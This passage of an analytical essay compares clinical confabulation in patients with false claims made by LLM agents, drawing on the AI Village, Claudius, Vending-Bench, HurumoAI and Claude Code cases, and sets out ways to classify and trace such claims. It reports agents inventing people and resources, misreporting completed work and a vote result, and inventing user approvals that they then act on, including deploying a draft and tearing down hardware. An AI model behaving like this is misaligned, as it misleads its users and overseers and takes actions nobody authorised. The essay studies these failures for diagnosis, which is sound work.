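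The evidence for this last claim is thin. Schnider cites unpublished data from his own group and a 1997 study by Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, that study found reality monitoring equally poor in one confabulating patient and in patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. If so, poor reality monitoring alone does not make someone confabulate. It could still be one of several causes, which Dalla Barba and La Corte report as the study's conclusion.

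One of Schnider's own cases also makes the distinction less clear. His group had not yet devised the two-run task when they tested the woman whose confabulations led to the 1996 study, so they gave her a conventional test. She saw pairs of words, one from a list learned an hour before and one from a list learned two hours before, and had to say which she had learned first. She recognised the words but could not put them in order, which requires a conscious judgement about where in the past a memory belongs.

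Johnson and her colleagues' framework also includes quick, automatic judgements, so a test that requires effort covers only part of it. Schnider also allows for a connection, and thinks filtering comes first. In his view, if a passing thought gets through unfiltered, the patient stores it as though it had really happened and later misjudges its source. Confabulating patients sometimes recall events they have only talked about as if they had lived through them.

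A person can be right about where a memory came from but wrong about whether it still applies, or the other way around. The lawyer who searched for her files had real memories of her career, but they did not apply that day. Someone else may forget whether they heard from a colleague or read in a timetable that the train leaves at six, and still be right about the time.

### What each account would predict for an agent

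These theories were written about human memory, but each can be applied to an agent that stores text and acts on it later.

| Account | What fails in the patient | What one would expect of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source monitoring | judging where an item came from | It reports its own guess as something a user told it, most often when the two look alike. |
| Strategic retrieval | searching memory and checking the result | It settles for the first plausible answer, and does better if it has to consult its records. |
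| Temporal consciousness | telling a single event from a routine | It reports a typical event, such as a Monday meeting, as having happened this Monday. |
| Reality filtering | sensing whether a memory refers to the present | It acts on an instruction or a fact that was correct last week. |

Agents have role labels, which people lack, to help them judge sources. Once compaction has removed those labels, the agent has only text, without the sounds, colours and sense of place that help people tell a real conversation from an imagined one. On the source monitoring account, an agent should therefore make more source errors after compaction than before, and more about an email it drafted than about a screenshot it received.

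The difference between the last row and the first matters in practice. Suppose a programming agent has moved to a new working folder, but its context window still contains the earlier message naming the old one. If the agent edits files in the old folder, it may have correctly identified the harness as the source of that message and failed only to notice that the message no longer applies. A date on the message might help, but a source label would not help much.

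A single episode seldom favours one account over the others. If an agent reports that Priya in finance approved the budget, and no Priya exists, it may have mistaken its own earlier guess for a message, accepted the first name that fitted, or turned general knowledge of offices into a specific event. Reality filtering explains this case least well, unless the agent once dealt with a real Priya. Researchers can tell the accounts apart only by comparing many episodes or by changing one condition at a time.

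### How far the comparison with patients holds

The most obvious difference is that a language model has no orbitofrontal cortex or hippocampus. Much of the evidence for the clinical accounts comes from where patients' lesions are, how fast their brains respond and how they recover, and none of it transfers to a model. The time course also differs. Schnider reports that virtually all patients who confuse reality after orbitofrontal damage eventually regain their sense of it, sometimes after many months. An agent's parameters do not recover in this way during a job. A false belief in its notes can stay there indefinitely, or disappear when someone deletes the file.

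Models also differ from most patients in that they often answer questions whose only correct answer is "I don't know". A minority of patients fill gaps in this way too, but Schnider found that gap-filling is unrelated to behaviorally spontaneous confabulation. So when an agent invents a meeting in reply to a question, the cause may be a general tendency to answer rather than a fault in how it keeps track of its own past.

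People also disagree about whether language models hold beliefs. If they do not, an agent cannot mistake a false memory for a true one in the way a patient does, however similar its words are. Clinicians face a milder version of this problem. Schnider's group could not tell whether the woman who invented unrealistic plans for her day believed in them, so they classified her by what she did. An observer can also classify an agent by what it does, without deciding what, if anything, it believes.

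The usual reply to these objections is that the comparison concerns function. Any system that stores information from several sources and uses it later can mix up the sources or use something out of date, whether it is made of neurons or software. This seems right, and it justifies borrowing questions and test designs from the clinical work, such as asking an agent about events that never happened, watching what it does as well as what it says, and testing separately whether it can tell where information came from and whether it can tell what is current.

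Researchers need to adapt these tests before using them on AI models. If both runs of Schnider's picture task were in a model's context window, the model could look back and find where the second run began, which no patient can do. A perfect score would show that the model can read its own record, but little about how it performs once the record is gone.

A shared function also does not imply a shared cause. An agent that fails a test designed for patients may not have a broken filter, and a treatment that helps patients may not help the agent. Researchers would have to establish the cause in the agent itself, for example by removing a suspect note and checking whether the false claim disappears.

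## Classifying an episode as provoked or spontaneous

Working out why an agent invented a colleague usually takes experiments, but anyone with the trajectory can classify the invention as provoked or spontaneous. The classification helps an operator decide where to look for more confabulations. Questioning the agent brings out provoked ones but can miss spontaneous ones completely, as an interview did with the patient A.G.

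Three questions are enough for most cases:

1. Did anything demand this information? The demand may be a person's question, a field in a form or a parameter that a tool requires.
2. Does the content come from real material that is out of place, or from nowhere in the record?
3. Did the agent act on it?

A confabulation is provoked if something required the agent to give the information, and spontaneous otherwise. A spontaneous confabulation that the agent acts on corresponds to Schnider's behaviorally spontaneous form. Where the content came from does not affect the classification, but it can help identify the cause.

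The questions work best when applied to one claim at a time, starting with its first appearance, because one episode can contain several kinds of confabulation. Suppose an agent makes up Priya in finance on Monday, without being asked, and saves her name in its notes. On Wednesday someone asks who approved the budget, and the agent opens the note and answers "Priya". Someone who read only Wednesday's log would call this provoked, even though Priya first appeared spontaneously on Monday.

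### What counts as a demand

A language model produces text only in response to other text, so one could object that all its confabulations are provoked. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) comes close to this view. It describes prompts that refer the model to a section that does not exist. Models often respond as if it did, which the paper likens to provoked confabulation in patients.

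The comparison suits that experiment because the prompt mentions the missing section. As a general rule, it would make "spontaneous" useless even for patients, because something sets off every remark a person makes. Pictures of foreign cities set off A.R.'s stories about her travels, but showing her the pictures was not the same as asking where she had been. For an agent, "spontaneous" has to mean that the particular fact was not requested, even though something in the context window must have led to it.

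One test is whether the agent's reply or tool call would have been incomplete without the kind of fact it invented. Suppose nobody has approved an order. If the purchasing tool rejects orders without an approver's name and the agent enters "Priya", the confabulation is provoked. If the tool requires only an item and a price, and the agent adds a comment that Priya has approved the purchase, it is spontaneous. A broad question also counts as a demand, so if an agent answers "What did you do today?" with an invented meeting, the confabulation is provoked even though nobody mentioned meetings.

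An agent filling in a form may be unable to leave a box empty. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) describes an internal test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved murder. To classify the details of that tip as provoked or spontaneous, one would need to know which boxes on the form were compulsory.

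A confabulation that meets a need is still spontaneous if nothing demanded it. The AI Village is a public project in which several agents, each with its own computer, pursue a shared goal and talk in a group chat. In spring 2025, the agents were planning an event when o3, a model from OpenAI, invented a budget and began looking for a venue with it. A budget would have been useful, but o3 could have searched for free venues or asked whether there was any money, so this confabulation was spontaneous. Later, users asked o3 for the result of a vote on whether it should stay in charge. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, o3 made up a result in its own favour without checking. Nine of the 13 votes had gone against it. That answer was provoked, if it was a confabulation rather than a lie.

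If an agent invents something new when contradicted, the episode also counts as provoked. A statement like "There is no Priya here" is not a question, but it presses the agent to defend its claim. A.R. likewise invented something new when doctors asked her why she had no photographs of her journeys.

Routine note-taking is harder to classify. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents in the Village take 40 actions and then have to decide what to add to their memory. The agent must record something at this step, but not any particular event. If an invented meeting first appears in these notes, it is provoked if the harness prompts the agent to list its meetings, and closer to spontaneous if the harness prompts it only for anything worth keeping. Anyone classifying such a case should quote the prompt so that others can challenge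 the classification.

Classifying an episode is in one respect easier with agents than with patients. An agent's operator can usually read all the text that was in the model's context, whereas a doctor can't list everything a patient saw or heard before a remark.

### Real material or none

Patients' confabulations mostly draw on their own past, but an agent's false claim can draw on its trajectory or on general knowledge from training. Nobody can thoroughly search the training data for the origin of an ordinary name, so "nowhere in the record" means only that the trajectory contains nothing like it.

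One set of emails from the Village contains both kinds. In late 2025, several Claude models promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but also that it had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails until Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. The charity and its reply were real, but the agents changed the reply's meaning. When the same group promoted a puzzle game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 quoted teachers who were using it in class. AI Village calls these testimonials fictional.

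Opus 4.1's notes contained the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's version side by side. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) would not call this confabulation. It reserves that word for errors that persist however the model is run, and links them to the absence of a relevant memory. If the model has the right information but misuses it, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, since more information will not help an agent that already has the correct fact in its notes. But a single trajectory can't show whether an error would persist under every change to how the model is run.

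An agent's own earlier remarks do not count as real material. Kozobarich recounts how agents in the Village hallucinated a document, spent a day searching for it, and thought humans were gaslighting them by saying it did not exist. Everything about the document in the agents' logs came from the agents themselves, so the logs were evidence only that they had searched for it.

### Acting on it

An agent acts on a false claim when it takes a step that would make sense only if the claim were true, such as emailing an invented colleague or searching for an invented file. Repeating the claim doesn't count as acting on it, even if the agent has to use a tool to send the message. Saving the claim in its notes is an intermediate case, because the agent hasn't yet acted on the claim but may do so in a later session.

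Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted on a false belief in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business built by the AI safety company Andon Labs in early 2025. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, describes the episode in Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality*. The model gave up and declared that it had stopped operating, although the simulation had no way to stop. When it saw the daily two-dollar fee still leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime. It got no reply because the simulation didn't include an FBI, and its messages became more and more urgent. The simulation did charge the fee, but the model would have had no reason to report it without the false belief that it had stopped operating.

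If an agent does not act, that may only mean it had no chance to. A chatbot without tools can't look for a colleague, however firmly it claims she exists. Similarly, a patient confined to bed has few ways to act on a false belief.

### Claudius, 31 March to 1 April 2025

The best-known case involves Claudius, the agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius was a Claude Sonnet 3.7 model with tools for web search, email, pricing and note-taking. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on Slack. Andon Labs ran the experiment with Anthropic and restocked the shelves.

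Some of Claudius's beliefs about its situation were false because its developers had misled it. They told it that it was using email when it was using Slack, and its email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without making this clear. If Claudius only repeated one of these falsehoods, it would have been misinformed rather than confabulating.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking plans, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real Andon Labs employee said so, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". That night, it said it had gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue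 blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius eventually noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It then wrote notes about a meeting with Anthropic security, saying it had been told there that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

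| Claim | Did anything demand it? | Where the content came from | Did Claudius act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk with Sarah | no sign of it | real company and real business; invented person | perhaps; it threatened to change suppliers |
| Visit to 742 Evergreen Terrace | yes, a challenge to its story | real business partner; address from a cartoon | no sign of it |
| Delivery in a blazer and tie | perhaps the delivery, but not the clothes | real shop and customers; a human body from general knowledge | it promised the delivery and, when challenged, wrote to security |
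| Meeting with security | not directly; employees were waiting for an explanation | real department and date; no meeting | yes, it explained itself and stopped claiming to be a person |

The conversation with Sarah is the best candidate for a spontaneous confabulation. Anthropic reports no question that led to it, although it would count as provoked if a message about late stock had prompted it. Claudius and Andon Labs did discuss restocking, so the invention was as ordinary as most patients' stories, and someone who did not know the company's staff could easily have believed it. The threat is weak evidence that Claudius acted on the belief, because Claudius may have been reacting to being contradicted rather than to anything Sarah had supposedly said.

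The agent mentioned the visit to Evergreen Terrace only after an employee had disputed its first story, so the episode counts as provoked under this procedure, like A.R.'s excuses. The visit was also much stranger than the claim it was meant to defend, so strangeness is no more reliable a sign of spontaneity in agents than in patients.

Claudius's promise to deliver an order in person, wearing a blazer, needs to be classified in two parts. A customer may well have asked when the order would arrive, so the promise to bring it could be an answer to a question. Nobody would have needed to know what Claudius planned to wear, so that detail is spontaneous even if the promise to deliver was provoked. Anthropic describes the agent at this stage as having snapped into roleplaying a human. If Claudius had only been playing a part, the claim would not count as confabulation, because Claudius would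 not have treated it as true. Its attempts to write to security suggest that it did take seriously the question of what it was.

The meeting is the hardest episode to classify. Claudius described it in a private note, not in reply to anyone, so it looks spontaneous. But employees had been questioning Claudius all morning, and the meeting supplied the explanation it owed them. The meeting also drew partly on earlier events, since Claudius had just tried to contact the security staff and its notes then contained the conversation that a reply might have led to. A person who mistook a planned conversation for a real one would be making a reality monitoring error. Claudius may have done something similar, but it could have written the same note by simply making up the most plausible end to the morning.

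Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the episode. The misleading setup may have contributed to Claudius's general confusion about who and where it was, but it can't explain why Claudius brought up Sarah, since nobody had mentioned her.

Claudius had also invented a payment account earlier, and for a time it told customers to send their money there. This episode was probably provoked, because customers needed to know where to pay and Claudius couldn't give them useful instructions without naming an account. The shop did take payments through Venmo, a payment app, so only the account was false.

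### The 93-person mailing list

In June 2025, o3 told the other agents in the AI Village about a mailing list of 93 people. The group wanted 100 guests for its event, a reading of a story the agents had written, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had just begun to publicise it. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* says that the list came up "for no apparent reason". The agents had a use for such a list, but nobody had asked o3 whether it had one. Nothing in the account suggests that the list existed. At about the same time, o3 also invented an alumni group on Slack.

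o3 acted on the claim straight away by telling Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up. Together with the absence of any demand, this makes the list the closest match among these cases to behaviorally spontaneous confabulation. Sonnet 3.7 took the message as an instruction to make a file, and created an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". There was now a real file whose name implied that someone had exported 93 contacts from somewhere.

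All four agents (o3, Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet 3.7 did much the same and added three venues. o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets. The agents finally gave up and accepted that there had never been a list.

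The Village ran only two hours a day then, so four days came to about eight hours of work. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* says the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time and attributes the spread of the belief to sycophantic agreement.

Only o3 made the list up, so it would be a mistake to record this as four agents confabulating. The other three took the list from real material, o3's message. When Opus 4 first looked for the list, it was acting on a colleague's report, much like the radiologist who believed MG. Opus 4 would have confabulated if it had said that it remembered seeing the 93 names. After people on the project corrected them, the agents no longer had a good reason to trust o3, but continuing to believe a false report is a different failure from inventing one.

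All four agents searched, so their logs would have looked alike if read separately. The order of events shows which agent started the searching.

### o3 and the laptop

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3. Transluce found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code, and defended these claims at length when users questioned them. In one conversation o3, which had no laptop, said that it had run a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and then copied the numbers into its answer.

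An explanation of this kind is provoked when it answers a user who asks where a number came from. No laptop appears in the conversation, but o3's training data must include many programmers who describe running something on theirs, so its claim to have used one resembles a patient's habit confabulation, except that the habits are other people's. Transluce suggested that the model may have made the claim because it no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier answer.

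We can't judge from a chat whether o3 would act on the claim, because it had no way to use the machine there. It could do more in the AI Village, where it made a similar claim a few weeks later. The agents wanted to phone a library about their event, but none of them could make calls. Opus 4 realised that it couldn't, Sonnet 3.7 asked the project's staff to call, and o3 insisted that it had a phone the whole team could rely on. The three models were in nearly the same position and only o3 confabulated, so the need for a phone can't fully explain why it did.

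### Can an answer to a trivia question be spontaneous?

*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from Kopelman's 1987 distinction. It describes spontaneous confabulation as confident, elaborate and internally coherent, and provoked confabulation as a shorter wrong answer to a direct question. It then classifies episodes using three measurements instead of a clinician's judgement.

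The first is token-level entropy, which stands in for how confidently the model delivers its answer. At each step a model assigns a probability pᵢ to every possible next token, and the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Token entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The paper also computes an elaboration ratio as a proxy for how much story the model builds around its answer. It treats the gap between a model's reported and actual confidence as a sign of failed self-monitoring.

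The experiment used 200 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, to trivia questions from TriviaQA. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them. The method classed 29% of all responses as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. With reasoning off, the model refused to answer 69% of the time. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would have shown the improvement but not the confabulations.

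To check the categories, of which there are six in all, the researchers labelled 50 examples by hand. The agreement was κ = 0.71, where

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the two labels agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, for example, a κ of 0.71 means that the labels matched in about 80% of cases. That is respectable for categories of this kind, though 50 examples are few to divide among six categories.

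Every response in the experiment was an answer to a question, so every confabulation in it was provoked in the clinical sense, even a long, assured answer to "Which river runs through Vienna?" The measurements may well distinguish two styles of wrong answer, but style doesn't show whether a confabulation is spontaneous, because some patients tell elaborate stories only when questioned. By judging confabulations on their style, the paper in effect returns to the older category of "fantastic" confabulation.

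A response to a trivia question can still contain a spontaneous claim. Suppose a model names the right river and adds that it looked the answer up that morning. Nobody asked how the model knew, and the added claim is the only part of the response about the model's own situation. To find spontaneous confabulations in question-and-answer data, researchers would therefore have to split each response into separate claims and leave out those that answer the question.

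Long agent runs are a better place to look for spontaneous confabulation, because most of what an agent writes there does not answer a question. The same paper's finding about refusals may still apply to these runs. If reasoning makes a model more likely to attempt an answer it doesn't have, forms and required parameters could become riskier, but the experiment would need to be repeated with larger models that use tools.

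### What accounts of newer models report

The agents in these three cases were models from the first half of 2025. Tekofsky reports that models from the end of the year were more truthful and stayed on task for longer. o3 habitually invented resources such as a phone or a budget, partly because it mistook its own placeholders for facts, and the project eventually removed o3. GPT-5.2 had not shown these failures, but it came out only in December 2025 and had spent weeks in the Village, compared with months for o3. The project runs a single copy of each model with one continuous memory, which makes it hard to separate the model's tendencies from that copy's history.

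Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, similarly said in the Latent Space interview that his main lesson from the original Vending-Bench was that the models of the time broke down when their context windows were very full. He agreed that later models have this problem less. The first version of Claudius ran on almost the same code as that simulation.

Newer agents still invent things about their surroundings. During a chess tournament in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to believe that a human was operating its computer and that this person was slowing down and needed coffee. No one is likely to have asked it who was moving the mouse, so the episode was probably spontaneous. Of the later cases, this one is most like Sarah, because the agent invented a person to explain an ordinary part of its work.

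Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a false claim about its own history during a game in which some agents secretly played saboteurs. According to Kozobarich, it posted a progress update in which it admitted to being a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet 4.5 denied having revealed anything. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the public chat. The denial was provoked, and it relied on a real distinction that did not apply here. But a saboteur in such a game has a strong reason to lie, so the episode is weak evidence that the model had lost track of what it said.

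In the same game, an agent running a DeepSeek model decided that the untidy indentation in GPT-5's code was a secret message. It assigned letters to the spaces, arrived at the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG and took this for a sign of sabotage, since the saboteurs' task was to hide a reference to an egg. The other agents joined in and voted GPT-5 out. Under the rules, everyone was supposed to look for saboteurs, so this false claim about a colleague was provoked.

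Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of real shops, and most of the problems reported there are not confabulation. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a small café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who told the Associated Press that Mona forgets what it has ordered once the order leaves the context window. Mona also bought 120 eggs although the café has no stove, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). Mona was wrong about the café both times, but it could have made either purchase without stating anything false, so these are not confabulations unless Mona also wrote that the cupboard was empty or that the kitchen could boil eggs.

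An agent called Luna manages the company's San Francisco shop. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports another case of forgetting, in which Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote when it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also says that Luna lied about what it had done in the store. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and "lied" implies an intent to deceive that only Luna's reasoning could reveal.

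Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) is also mainly concerned with intent. The company had already found deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It considered Opus 4.8 an improvement and Claude Fable 5 a step back, and it thinks these models find ways to justify bad behaviour to themselves. If such an agent tells a supplier that a nonexistent colleague has approved a refund, the claim may look exactly like the one about Sarah. Whoever classifies it should therefore read the agent's reasoning for signs of a plan before asking whether anything required the claim.

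## Tracing where a false belief came from

An operator who wants to classify a false claim needs to know how it first appeared. Preventing the next one also requires knowing what the agent built the claim from and why it lasted, so the operator has to trace the claim both backwards and forwards through the trajectory.

### The method

Suppose an agent tells its operator on Friday that Priya in finance approved the budget, and no Priya works there. The operator can trace the claim in four steps:

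1. Find the first mention. Search the whole trajectory, including notes, summaries and tool calls, for the name and for other wordings such as "finance signed off".
2. Look for support before that point. A message or tool result might have given rise to the claim. The agent's own earlier text doesn't count.
3. Follow every copy into notes, summaries, handoff files, emails and the logs of other agents.
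4. Remove the suspected cause, restart the agent from an earlier point and see whether the claim comes back.

In this invented case, the name might first appear in a summary that the model wrote during compaction on Monday. The only related earlier text is a colleague's message, "check with finance first". The name then appears in the agent's notes on Tuesday and in an email to another agent on Wednesday. By Friday, the agent was getting the claim from the note rather than from the summary where it began. Deleting the note might correct Friday's answer, but the other agent would still have the email, and the model could invent another name the next time it writes a summary.

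The last step is worth doing because the agent might have given the same name on Friday without the note that contains the claim. Models also answer differently from run to run, so the operator should repeat both versions several times.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define the origin of an error in this causal way, for tasks with a known right answer. Let y(τ) be the final answer of trajectory τ, y\* the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ the trajectory that results from correcting step t and letting the agent carry on from there. The error began at the earliest step t for which

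y(τ) ≠ y\* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y\*.

Even people find it hard to identify the step that caused a hallucination. Ten annotators with graduate training in AI labelled 693 trajectories. At first they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a trajectory contained a hallucination (a category that here includes faulty reasoning and tool use), but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, found the step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with eleven or more.

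The benchmark tested models from 2025 and left out the cases on which four models all agreed, so a current model may well do better on an ordinary log. But the trajectories averaged only 7.6 steps, while an agent that works for weeks takes thousands. An operator can have a model search the log, but should still read the passages it finds.

The false beliefs in the documented cases come from a few kinds of error, which leave different signs in the trajectory. Most are failures of source monitoring, in which the agent is wrong about where its information came from. In the last kind, the agent identifies the source correctly but is wrong about what is true now.

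| Route | What the trajectory shows | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning is missing | an answer, then an account of how the agent got it that nothing supports | source monitoring: the agent presents a guess as a memory |
| A placeholder loses its label | "made up" beside an item at first, but not in later copies | source monitoring: the agent's own example becomes a fact |
| The agent saves an invention and reads it back | an unsupported statement, then a note, then repetitions | reality monitoring, and sometimes knowing what holds now |
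| Roles get mixed up | a message in the user's voice that the user never sent | source monitoring: who said it |
| Similar agents get mixed up | a real event in another agent's history | source monitoring: who did it |
| Retelling adds detail | a real message, then versions that claim more and more | source monitoring, at least in part |
| An expected event counts as done | a forecast, but no confirmation | knowing what holds now |

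### When the reasoning is missing

Many systems discard a model's written reasoning when the user sends the next message, though they usually keep it between tool calls. Anthropic's interface discards it for older models and keeps it by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. If the reasoning has been discarded and the user asks how the model arrived at a number, the model's context contains the number and the question but not the working. The model can report that the working is missing, or it can describe a method that might have produced the number.

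Transluce offered this as a possible explanation for o3's story about its laptop. It is plausible and fits Kopelman's account of provoked confabulation, but o3 might have told the same story even with access to its reasoning.

A model does not always invent an answer when the record of its earlier reasoning is missing. In an informal trial with a single model, a user had Claude Opus 4.8 solve a problem in its reasoning and asked for the solution in the next message. The model answered that it could not retrieve it. A proper test would ask a model the same question many times, with the earlier reasoning in the context window half the time, and count the invented methods in each half.

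This route shows up in the trajectory as an explanation that comes after the answer and matches no earlier tool call. If the agent says it ran a script, the trajectory should contain a call that ran it.

### A placeholder loses its label

Programmers routinely write made-up values, such as "user@example.com", that they plan to replace later. o3 did this often in the AI Village. When it started with an empty memory file and got stuck creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password. When the agents had to make personal websites, it invented a person called Alex Doe. Another time, it failed to find data it needed and recorded in its memory that it was creating "synthetic" data instead.

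At that stage o3 had labelled the data correctly. AI Village suggests that the label disappears later, when the agent compresses its memory. A summary has to leave something out, and words in brackets are easy to cut. An entry such as "Twitter: @alexd (made up, not registered)" would become "Twitter: @alexd", and the agent would have no reason to doubt it in a later session.

The first half of this account is well supported, because o3's memory contained the invented data and the other agents did not share the habit. The second half is the project's guess. AI Village checked and reports that o3 often invented placeholders and later forgot they were fake, but it gives no count and shows no entry before and after compression. Anyone with the full trajectory could settle the question by comparing successive versions of the memory file to find where the label disappears.

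A placeholder can also become true. If o3 had later registered the account under the name it made up, the name would have been correct from then on, so tracing the belief requires checking whether o3 ever did so.

### The agent saves an invention and reads it back

In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up called HurumoAI and staffed it with AI agents. Each agent had a memory document that recorded its conversations, which it consulted in later ones. Ratliff gave Kyle, the chief executive, only a basic role as someone thinking of founding a start-up. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff says he then phoned Kyle and asked about his background. Kyle answered that he had gone to Stanford and worked at two start-ups. This answer went into his memory document, and whenever anyone asked again, Kyle repeated the story and it was recorded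 again. The document grew to about 300 pages.

All those copies come from one phone call, so the later ones add no evidence. Someone who opened the document at random would find a consistent life story, so it is important to find the first mention.

Kyle's claimed years at Stanford are a doubtful example of confabulation. Ratliff had asked for a founder, so Kyle may have invented a past only to play the part. Ratliff warns that no one can judge such an experiment without seeing the system prompt, because small changes to it alter how agents behave. The search for what supports an agent's claim should therefore include its system prompt.

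False reports of work are better examples of confabulation. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how Ash, the agent serving as chief technology officer, reported in detail that mobile performance was up 40% when nobody had done any development. These inventions then stayed in the agents' memories as facts. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimates that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up, but that is his impression, not a count.

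Outsiders could also give Kyle false memories. If a stranger mentioned a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would agree, add details such as where they had eaten, and save the trip to his memory. The first mention of the trip is then a real message, which could be mistaken for evidence that the trip happened. The stranger misinformed Kyle about the trip, and Kyle confabulated the details he added.

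HurumoAI also shows why the operator needs to know what the model read. Ratliff could not tell which parts of the 300 pages the software passed to Kyle in a given conversation. Kyle occasionally denied being an AI, although that fact was in his memory document.

These are anecdotes about agents whose full logs have not been published. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) provides measurements. It studied Reflexion, a design in which an agent that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The agent used gpt-3.5-turbo and attempted tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The simulation restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

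To find agents that had stopped learning, the researchers measured how often reflections repeated earlier ones. If an agent has written n reflections and k of them closely match an earlier one, the reflection repetition rate is

RRR = k / (n − 1).

Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had a rate of 0.5 or more. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks, and none named the object the task was about. One task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of the agent's reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave.

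Dixit and colleagues count any reflection that omits the right object as confabulated. This is too broad, since "I should have searched the drawers first" omits the object and may still be true. The tomato example is a clear case of confabulation. In another task, the agent's first attempts followed a search route based on the layout of a previous room. That looks more like an outdated belief, because the route may once have been right.

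The researchers then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, having previously needed seven and eight attempts. This is the best evidence for this route because wiping the memory removed the problem, though only for two tasks. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, and Dixit and colleagues take this to mean that those tasks were too hard for it. That is uncertain, because they report that the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve with memory, but elsewhere count none of them as solved. If the agent did eventually solve them, some of its memories may have helped.

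The model is also old. When the researchers repeated the experiment with gpt-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the right object. But gpt-4o-mini still solved only two of the tasks, and it made new mistakes, such as copying planning text from its reflections into its commands.

### Roles get mixed up

In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to preview an article and list its five worst errors. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that the agent found five bad typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent told him that he had written the message. In another session, it asked whether it should continue a search for flights, then replied as if it were Dwyer, saying that it had done enough and that he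 would check the other routes by hand.

Other users had similar experiences. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) reports that Claude told itself to tear down a user's rented H100, a powerful AI chip, and then attributed the order to the user. In another transcript, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval. In spring 2026, users who left Claude Code monitoring training runs found that between checks it sometimes wrote a message labelled as coming from a human and then obeyed it. Some of these messages told it to monitor the run differently. The users saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

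Inventing an instruction from the user is more dangerous than inventing a colleague, because agents give the user's instructions priority over most other text. An agent that invents permission to skip a test can skip it while believing it is following instructions.

Dwyer at first thought the harness was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why the model was so confident. The timing gave this some support, because he saw the problem several times in one day and then not again for months, as a faulty update might cause. But after he published, readers told him of similar behaviour in other interfaces and from other companies' models, and he added their doubts to his article.

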